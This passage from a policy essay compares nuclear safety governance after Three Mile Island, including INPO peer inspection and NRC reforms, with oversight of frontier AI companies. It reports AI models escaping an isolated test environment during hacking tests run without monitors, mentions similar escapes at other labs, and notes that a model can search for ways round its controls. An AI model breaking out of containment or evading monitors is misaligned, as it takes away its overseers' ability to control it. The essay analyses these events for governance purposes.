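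Examples of people treating compliance as safety are harder to find at AI companies, because these companies have far fewer detailed rules to comply with than nuclear plants do. They mostly follow policies they wrote themselves. Kroll and colleagues warn that documents and audits can turn into rituals, with nobody checking whether they reduce risk. The July incident is a narrower parallel, in that OpenAI's monitors covered much of the company's work but not the hacking tests, much as the NRC's "safety-related" label didn't cover the relief valve.

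In an AI company, the closest parallel to the regulator's habit of putting licensing first is letting a launch date take precedence over an unresolved safety problem. The evidence for this parallel is more direct, because the executives reportedly gave the release schedule as their reason when they answered the two employees. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) adds that, according to five people, some staff had raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team weeks after the July incident, but the company denies this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

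OpenAI's response to the incident is evidence on the other side. The company paused part of its training, moved staff to safety and security work, and in August was still holding back its largest planned training run. By the end of September it had also announced that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). These steps followed a public embarrassment, so they are weak evidence of how the company behaves in ordinary times. Still, giving up a release is costly, and very different from telling employees that the models had to come out on time.

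Nearly all of this concerns OpenAI. 杨 reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes from test environments, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic, said that other AI companies were not much better. But an escape shows that containment failed, not what people had assumed beforehand. The commission cautioned that its conclusion held only so far as the institution it studied was typical, and the same caution applies to inferring a shared mindset among AI companies from events at OpenAI.

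### Unreliable models and outspoken executives

Because the safety equipment had largely worked, the commission could tell the nuclear industry to focus more on people. Nobody can give that assurance about frontier AI models. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment that held its models, but they escaped by combining previously unknown weaknesses. A company that shifted its focus from its models to its management might neglect the models, which are the part of the problem it understands least.

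Barkett and colleagues accept some of this. An engineer can measure the erosion of a seal, but it is often unclear whether an odd response from an AI model is a warning or normal behaviour. They answer that this adds to the concern, because people cannot correct a problem they cannot see. They also want companies to treat interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, as a precondition for safety. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI companies are exempt from organisational failure, but in making it they concede that much of the remedy is technical.

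Kroll and colleagues deny that AI is exceptional. They argue that complex software has always surprised its makers, and that well-run organisations have sometimes stayed safe with unreliable parts by managing those parts' limitations. The effect of ChatGPT's ordinary protections on the models' behaviour gives their argument some support. However, an AI model, unlike a cooling pump, can search for a way round its controls.

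I think the objection defeats any simple advice to worry about people instead of equipment, a distinction that was already weak in 1979.

It weakens the idea of a mindset less, because a company's assumptions determine how far it will trust a model it does not understand.

"Complacency" also seems the wrong word for an industry whose leaders talk openly about catastrophe. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level that could allow a real loss of control. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that people in AI safety are far more aware of the risks than NASA, the NRC or Boeing were at a comparable stage, and that talk of safety is part of some companies' commercial identity. They argue that awareness does not prevent drift while the organisation's structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

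The history of Three Mile Island supports their argument. The NRC had the WASH-1400 study's figures on small leaks but made no systematic use of them. Similarly, OpenAI had built monitors for this kind of misbehaviour but ran the hacking tests without them. AI executives already call their technology dangerous, as the commission wanted the nuclear industry to do, but the reported answer to the two employees suggests that saying so may change little when a release is due.

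Barkett and colleagues propose tracking revisions to AI companies' published safety policies over several years to find out whether the companies are learning or drifting. A learning company's changes should follow new information about safety, while a drifting company's changes should follow competitive events and make the wording more permissive. The researchers leave this study for future work.

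## Changing the mindset through regulators and industry inspection

The commissioners blamed attitudes, which nobody can change by order, but most of their recommendations dealt with things a government or a company can order, such as who runs an agency, who inspects a plant and what an operator has to learn. The nuclear industry has operated under the resulting changes for more than four decades, so its history is the best available evidence on whether such measures change a mindset.

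### What the commission asked for and what it got

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island proposed replacing the NRC's five-member board with a single administrator from outside the agency, whom the president could dismiss. A separate oversight committee of up to 15 people, including at least one state governor and members of the public, would monitor both the regulator and the industry and report every year. The new agency would set deadlines for resolving "generic" safety problems, make unannounced inspections and fine companies that withheld safety information. It would presume in favour of a safety improvement unless the costs clearly outweighed the benefits.

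The commission argued that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety", so companies also had to set and police their own standards. It suggested that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities had just created, might do this. It also recommended that each utility have a safety group reporting to senior management. Operators would train at accredited institutions that taught the basic science of reactors, and would practise emergencies on simulators.

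In his *Remarks Announcing Actions in Response to the Commission's Report* (1979), delivered on 7 December, President Carter agreed with "the letter and the spirit" of the recommendations and asked agencies to carry out virtually all of them. But he kept the five-member commission. His reorganisation plan, which he explained to Congress in *Message of the President* (1980), made the chairman the NRC's chief executive and the one person in charge during an emergency. The commissioners still decided policy by majority vote. Four of the five then in office had opposed replacing the commission with a single administrator. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989), the Senate passed a bill in 1988 to make that change, but the House did not act on it.

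Carter set up the oversight committee in March 1980 under Bruce Babbitt, who had sat on the Kemeny Commission. The committee reported on reactor licensing in July 1981, and the government then abolished it.

Training changed much more. The NRC raised the pass mark in its examinations and required every utility to have access to a simulator. Reactor makers and utilities also rewrote the emergency procedures. The old procedures required operators to diagnose an accident before choosing the right instructions, which the operators at Three Mile Island could not do. Under the new ones, operators got the plant into a safe condition first and worked out the cause afterwards. In 1982 Congress ordered the NRC to issue rules or guidance on training, and the following August an accrediting board meeting at INPO approved its first five training programmes, all at the Oconee plant in South Carolina.

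Most of these facts come from the NRC's account of its own progress, which is likely to be generous. John Ahearne, who had chaired the NRC after the accident, gave a less flattering account in *Three Mile Island and Bhopal* (1986). He found the discussions of operator qualifications the most frustrating. Better operators would have needed higher pay, and utilities could not accept operators earning more than many managers. Ahearne estimated that the impact of the accident halved about every two years.

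### How INPO works

The utilities set up INPO themselves, without legislation, and they pay for it and oversee it. But they also gave it the authority to press any one of them to change. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member.

INPO's inspectors include experienced people from other plants, who know where problems tend to go unnoticed. They visit each plant periodically, watch how people work and compare what they see with INPO's performance standards, which go beyond the NRC's rules. INPO also monitors data from the plants between visits and shares lessons from each plant with the others. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, as saying that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

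INPO then rates the plant and shows the ratings to the chief executives of the member companies, but not to the public. An executive whose plant did badly has to face the others. In the Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), an electricity executive named Morris said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." INPO's ratings therefore reach the chief executives, whereas the warnings before Three Mile Island had mostly stalled much lower down.

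Insurance gives the ratings and inspections more weight. Insurers use INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Jack Devanney, a blogger who wants insurers to take over much of nuclear regulation, thinks a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, also makes the owners of all plants contribute if an accident at any one plant causes very large damages. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with INPO's creation.

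Another reason for the utilities to care about one another's plants was that a second serious accident might turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard book on INPO, takes its title from this idea. Rees calls the arrangement "communitarian regulation", meaning that the companies hold one another to shared standards as members of a community, and judges it a surprising success. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* reports that Rees found four themes in the Kemeny recommendations: management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience and professionalism. INPO works on all four, none of which is about equipment.

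But this account explains the companies' behavior largely by self-interest, and a company can behave differently under pressure without thinking differently. INPO seems to vindicate Pigford's view that attitudes are symptoms, because it changed the pressures on the companies.

### The record since 1979

American plants run better than they did in the 1980s, when they produced only a little over 60 per cent of the electricity they could have produced running constantly at full power, less than plants in France, Japan or West Germany. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2000 they had begun to exceed 90 per cent. Reliability and safety are different, but they overlap because every emergency shutdown tests the equipment and the operators. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns.

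INPO's share of the credit is hard to establish because every utility joined, leaving no plants outside it for comparison. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits the utilities' own culture, a strong NRC, INPO, and a shift in the NRC's attention towards the largest risks, without separating their effects. Even Devanney, who thinks INPO far more effective than the NRC, attributes much of the improvement in the 1980s to rising demand for electricity in a country that had built too many power stations.

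In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the thick steel, and only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding in the pressure. The corrosion had continued for years while both INPO and the NRC repeatedly inspected the plant. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February. Its inspector general later concluded that the cost of an early shutdown to the utility had strongly influenced that decision.

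The lining held, so this was not an accident in the ordinary sense, but it is the strongest evidence that attitudes had not fully changed. More than 20 years after the commission complained that the NRC put the industry's convenience first, the agency gave a utility extra time to run a reactor without knowing that its lid was damaged.

Critics trace such leniency to the 1990s. The NRC had become much tougher after 1979, issuing eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. *After Three Mile Island*, published in The Nation, dates the change to the Republican Congress elected in 1994, which moved to cut the agency's staff by almost half and restrict its inspections. At a hearing in July 1998, Senator Pete Domenici threatened the NRC's chair, Shirley Jackson, with the loss of a third of the agency's budget unless it changed its approach. By the end of the decade, violations and fines had dropped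 sharply.

Longstreth and colleagues give the same account with more sympathy for the industry. In a 1994 survey commissioned by utilities, 41 per cent of plant employees reported that the NRC had retaliated when they did not do what it asked. The agency's inspector general found that inspectors had no clear idea how to focus on what mattered most for safety. In 2000 the NRC introduced a system that matches its response to the importance of each problem. The industry praised it, as did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry. A fall in fines might therefore reflect better plants, better-targeted regulation or a timid regulator, though Davis-Besse suggests that timidity was at least part of the reason.

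### Pressure on the NRC and the reactor startups

The pressure is greater now. In an order signed in May 2025, President Trump accused the NRC of "trying to insulate Americans from the most remote risks". The order required the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, decide on licences by fixed deadlines and cut staff outside reactor licensing. Trump also dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. Longstreth and colleagues favour faster licensing but warn that the NRC could lose the public's confidence if it is restructured too much.

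In 2025 a writer on the other side of this dispute also cited the Kemeny Commission, urging Trump in City Journal to finish the job by abolishing the NRC, as the commission had thought necessary. The citation is accurate as far as it goes, but the commission wanted a new agency because the old one had paid too little attention to safety, while the writer wants one "fit for a nuclear resurgence".

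Some of the pressure comes from AI. In a report for the AI Now Institute, Sofia Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies' demand for electricity has become a reason to weaken long-established safety standards and the independence of nuclear regulators. They also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the firms meant to supply their power.

Nieh has justified plans for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That means relying on INPO, which the utilities formed partly to avoid harsher government action. If each body's strength depends on the other's, cutting NRC inspections because self-regulation works may weaken self-regulation.

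The new reactor companies have less reason to join INPO than the utilities had. Camacho found in April 2026 that, of nine companies in a federal programme to speed up new reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to a system developed for much larger reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said newcomers question any cost that does not add to their profits and have not yet seen INPO's benefits for themselves.

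On 21 July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor developer to join INPO as a full member (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). It already had a construction permit from the NRC and was building a plant in Wyoming, so it was close to having a reactor it could lose, as the older utilities did in 1979.

### An INPO for AI companies

In October 2026, Akhil Bhardwaj made the most direct proposal to copy INPO for AI in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece for Live Science. Bhardwaj thinks the largest AI companies increasingly see themselves as "hostages of one another", and that the nuclear industry offers them a blueprint. He still regards government regulation as essential, but asks whether the companies can act on their own before they lose their credibility and end up in court over a serious accident.

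Bhardwaj uses the word "hostages" for two different problems. In the nuclear industry, an accident at one company damages all the others, so each has a reason to inspect the rest. The other problem is a race. If one company releases a dangerous model without proper safeguards, its rivals may feel that they have to follow, or that they now have permission to. This gives companies a reason to cut corners together, and peer inspection does nothing to stop it unless the inspectors can make everyone slow down at once.

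In 1979, most utilities had a local monopoly, and state regulators set their prices, often allowing them to recover the cost of safety improvements from customers. So a utility lost nothing by teaching another how to avoid a shutdown. AI companies, by contrast, compete for the same customers and staff, and Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even though their leaders are asking for one. INPO survived when some states later opened their electricity markets to competition, so rivalry alone need not rule out a similar body for AI, but by then the utilities had worked together for years.

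The similarity between nuclear plants has a closer parallel in AI. Utilities ran a few types of reactor from a handful of suppliers, which is why a lesson from Davis-Besse could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Frontier AI companies also build broadly similar models and have reported similar escapes from test environments, so they could learn a lot from one another. But an inspector from a rival company would see trade secrets.

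No law makes AI companies share liability for each other's accidents. An AI company might gain customers when a competitor fails, whereas a utility's customers could not switch to another supplier. Insurers could provide some of the missing pressure by requiring inspections, but only if AI companies needed insurance as much as nuclear plants do.

Finally, INPO has always had the NRC behind it, since a utility that ignored INPO still needed an NRC licence to operate. No American statute requires an AI company to hold a licence before it trains or releases a model, though the government may influence releases by other means. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House that they called "morally binding". According to James Görgen's *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026), the accord recommends internal controls and leaves audits to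 the companies' own boards. No public authority receives the results or can punish a company that breaks its word. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) calls for binding enforcement or federal oversight to back the accord. Tom Wheeler takes much the same view in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

Unlike INPO, the accord has neither inspectors from other companies nor a regulator. A board that audits its own company is more like Metropolitan Edison's quality assurance programme than an inspection by people who run other plants.

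The reactor startups may be a better guide to AI companies than the old utilities are. They compete with one another, their designs differ, and many have founders from Silicon Valley. Most had no reactor running when INPO approached them. Most have so far held back from joining, even though INPO already exists and has a good record. AI companies would have to build their own body from nothing, so the comparison suggests that goodwill will not be enough. The comparison is limited, though, because many of the startups have only designs on paper, while AI companies have products in use and have already had public failures.

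### Auditors, investigators and regulators

Outside auditors would avoid one of these difficulties, because a company could open its records without showing them to a rival. A proposal for "frontier AI auditing", published in January 2026, would give independent auditors access to confidential information so that they could check companies' claims about safety and security. But the auditors would lack INPO's other advantage, which is that chief executives have to answer to their peers, so someone else, such as an insurer or a government, would have to care about the result.

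Some have also called for a federal agency to investigate AI incidents and for a congressional commission on AI. The Kemeny Commission owed much of its success to its subpoenas and its independence, but it dissolved after its work was done, and the committee meant to monitor progress lasted little more than a year. A congressional commission on AI could diagnose the problem equally well and have as little power over what happened next.

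A permanent investigator would last longer, but regulators tend not to want one. In 1984 Congress told the NRC to study the need for an independent body to investigate nuclear incidents. Brookhaven National Laboratory did the study and found the NRC's investigations technically competent, but still recommended a separate office of nuclear safety established by law. The NRC decided that its own staff could do the job. The case for independence is stronger for AI, because at present the company that caused an incident usually holds most of the evidence.

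Any of these bodies could also grow too close to the industry, as one NRC commissioner thought the NRC had by 1979. In November 2026 there were reports that staff at the federal government's AI testing centre answer informally to the White House, which also wants American AI companies to stay ahead of China's. The comparison with the NRC is an inference and needs care, because the Kemeny Commission did not object to presidential control itself and proposed an administrator whom the president could dismiss. But it wanted that person to have the Senate's consent, a substantial term and a legal duty to put safety first, with an outside committee reporting on the agency to Congress. Informal supervision offers none of these protections, and outsiders cannot tell whether a test result was softened to help a company or a policy.

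Giving such a regulator more rules to enforce would not by itself solve the problem. The commission had warned about complex regulations, but the NRC responded to the accident by adding many more. In a 1981 survey, plant operators complained that the stream of new orders and reporting duties distracted them from running their plants safely. They had an interest in saying so, but the agency's inspector general made a similar criticism in 1997. By then, a scandal at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had led the NRC to enforce every rule strictly, including many that mattered little. Devanney describes a manager at a university research reactor who put an obvious, harmless mistake in the paperwork before each NRC inspection. The inspector found it, the manager apologised, and both were satisfied. An AI company that has to file long safety documents could easily do the same, so inspectors would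 need the time and skill to watch people at work, as INPO's inspectors do.
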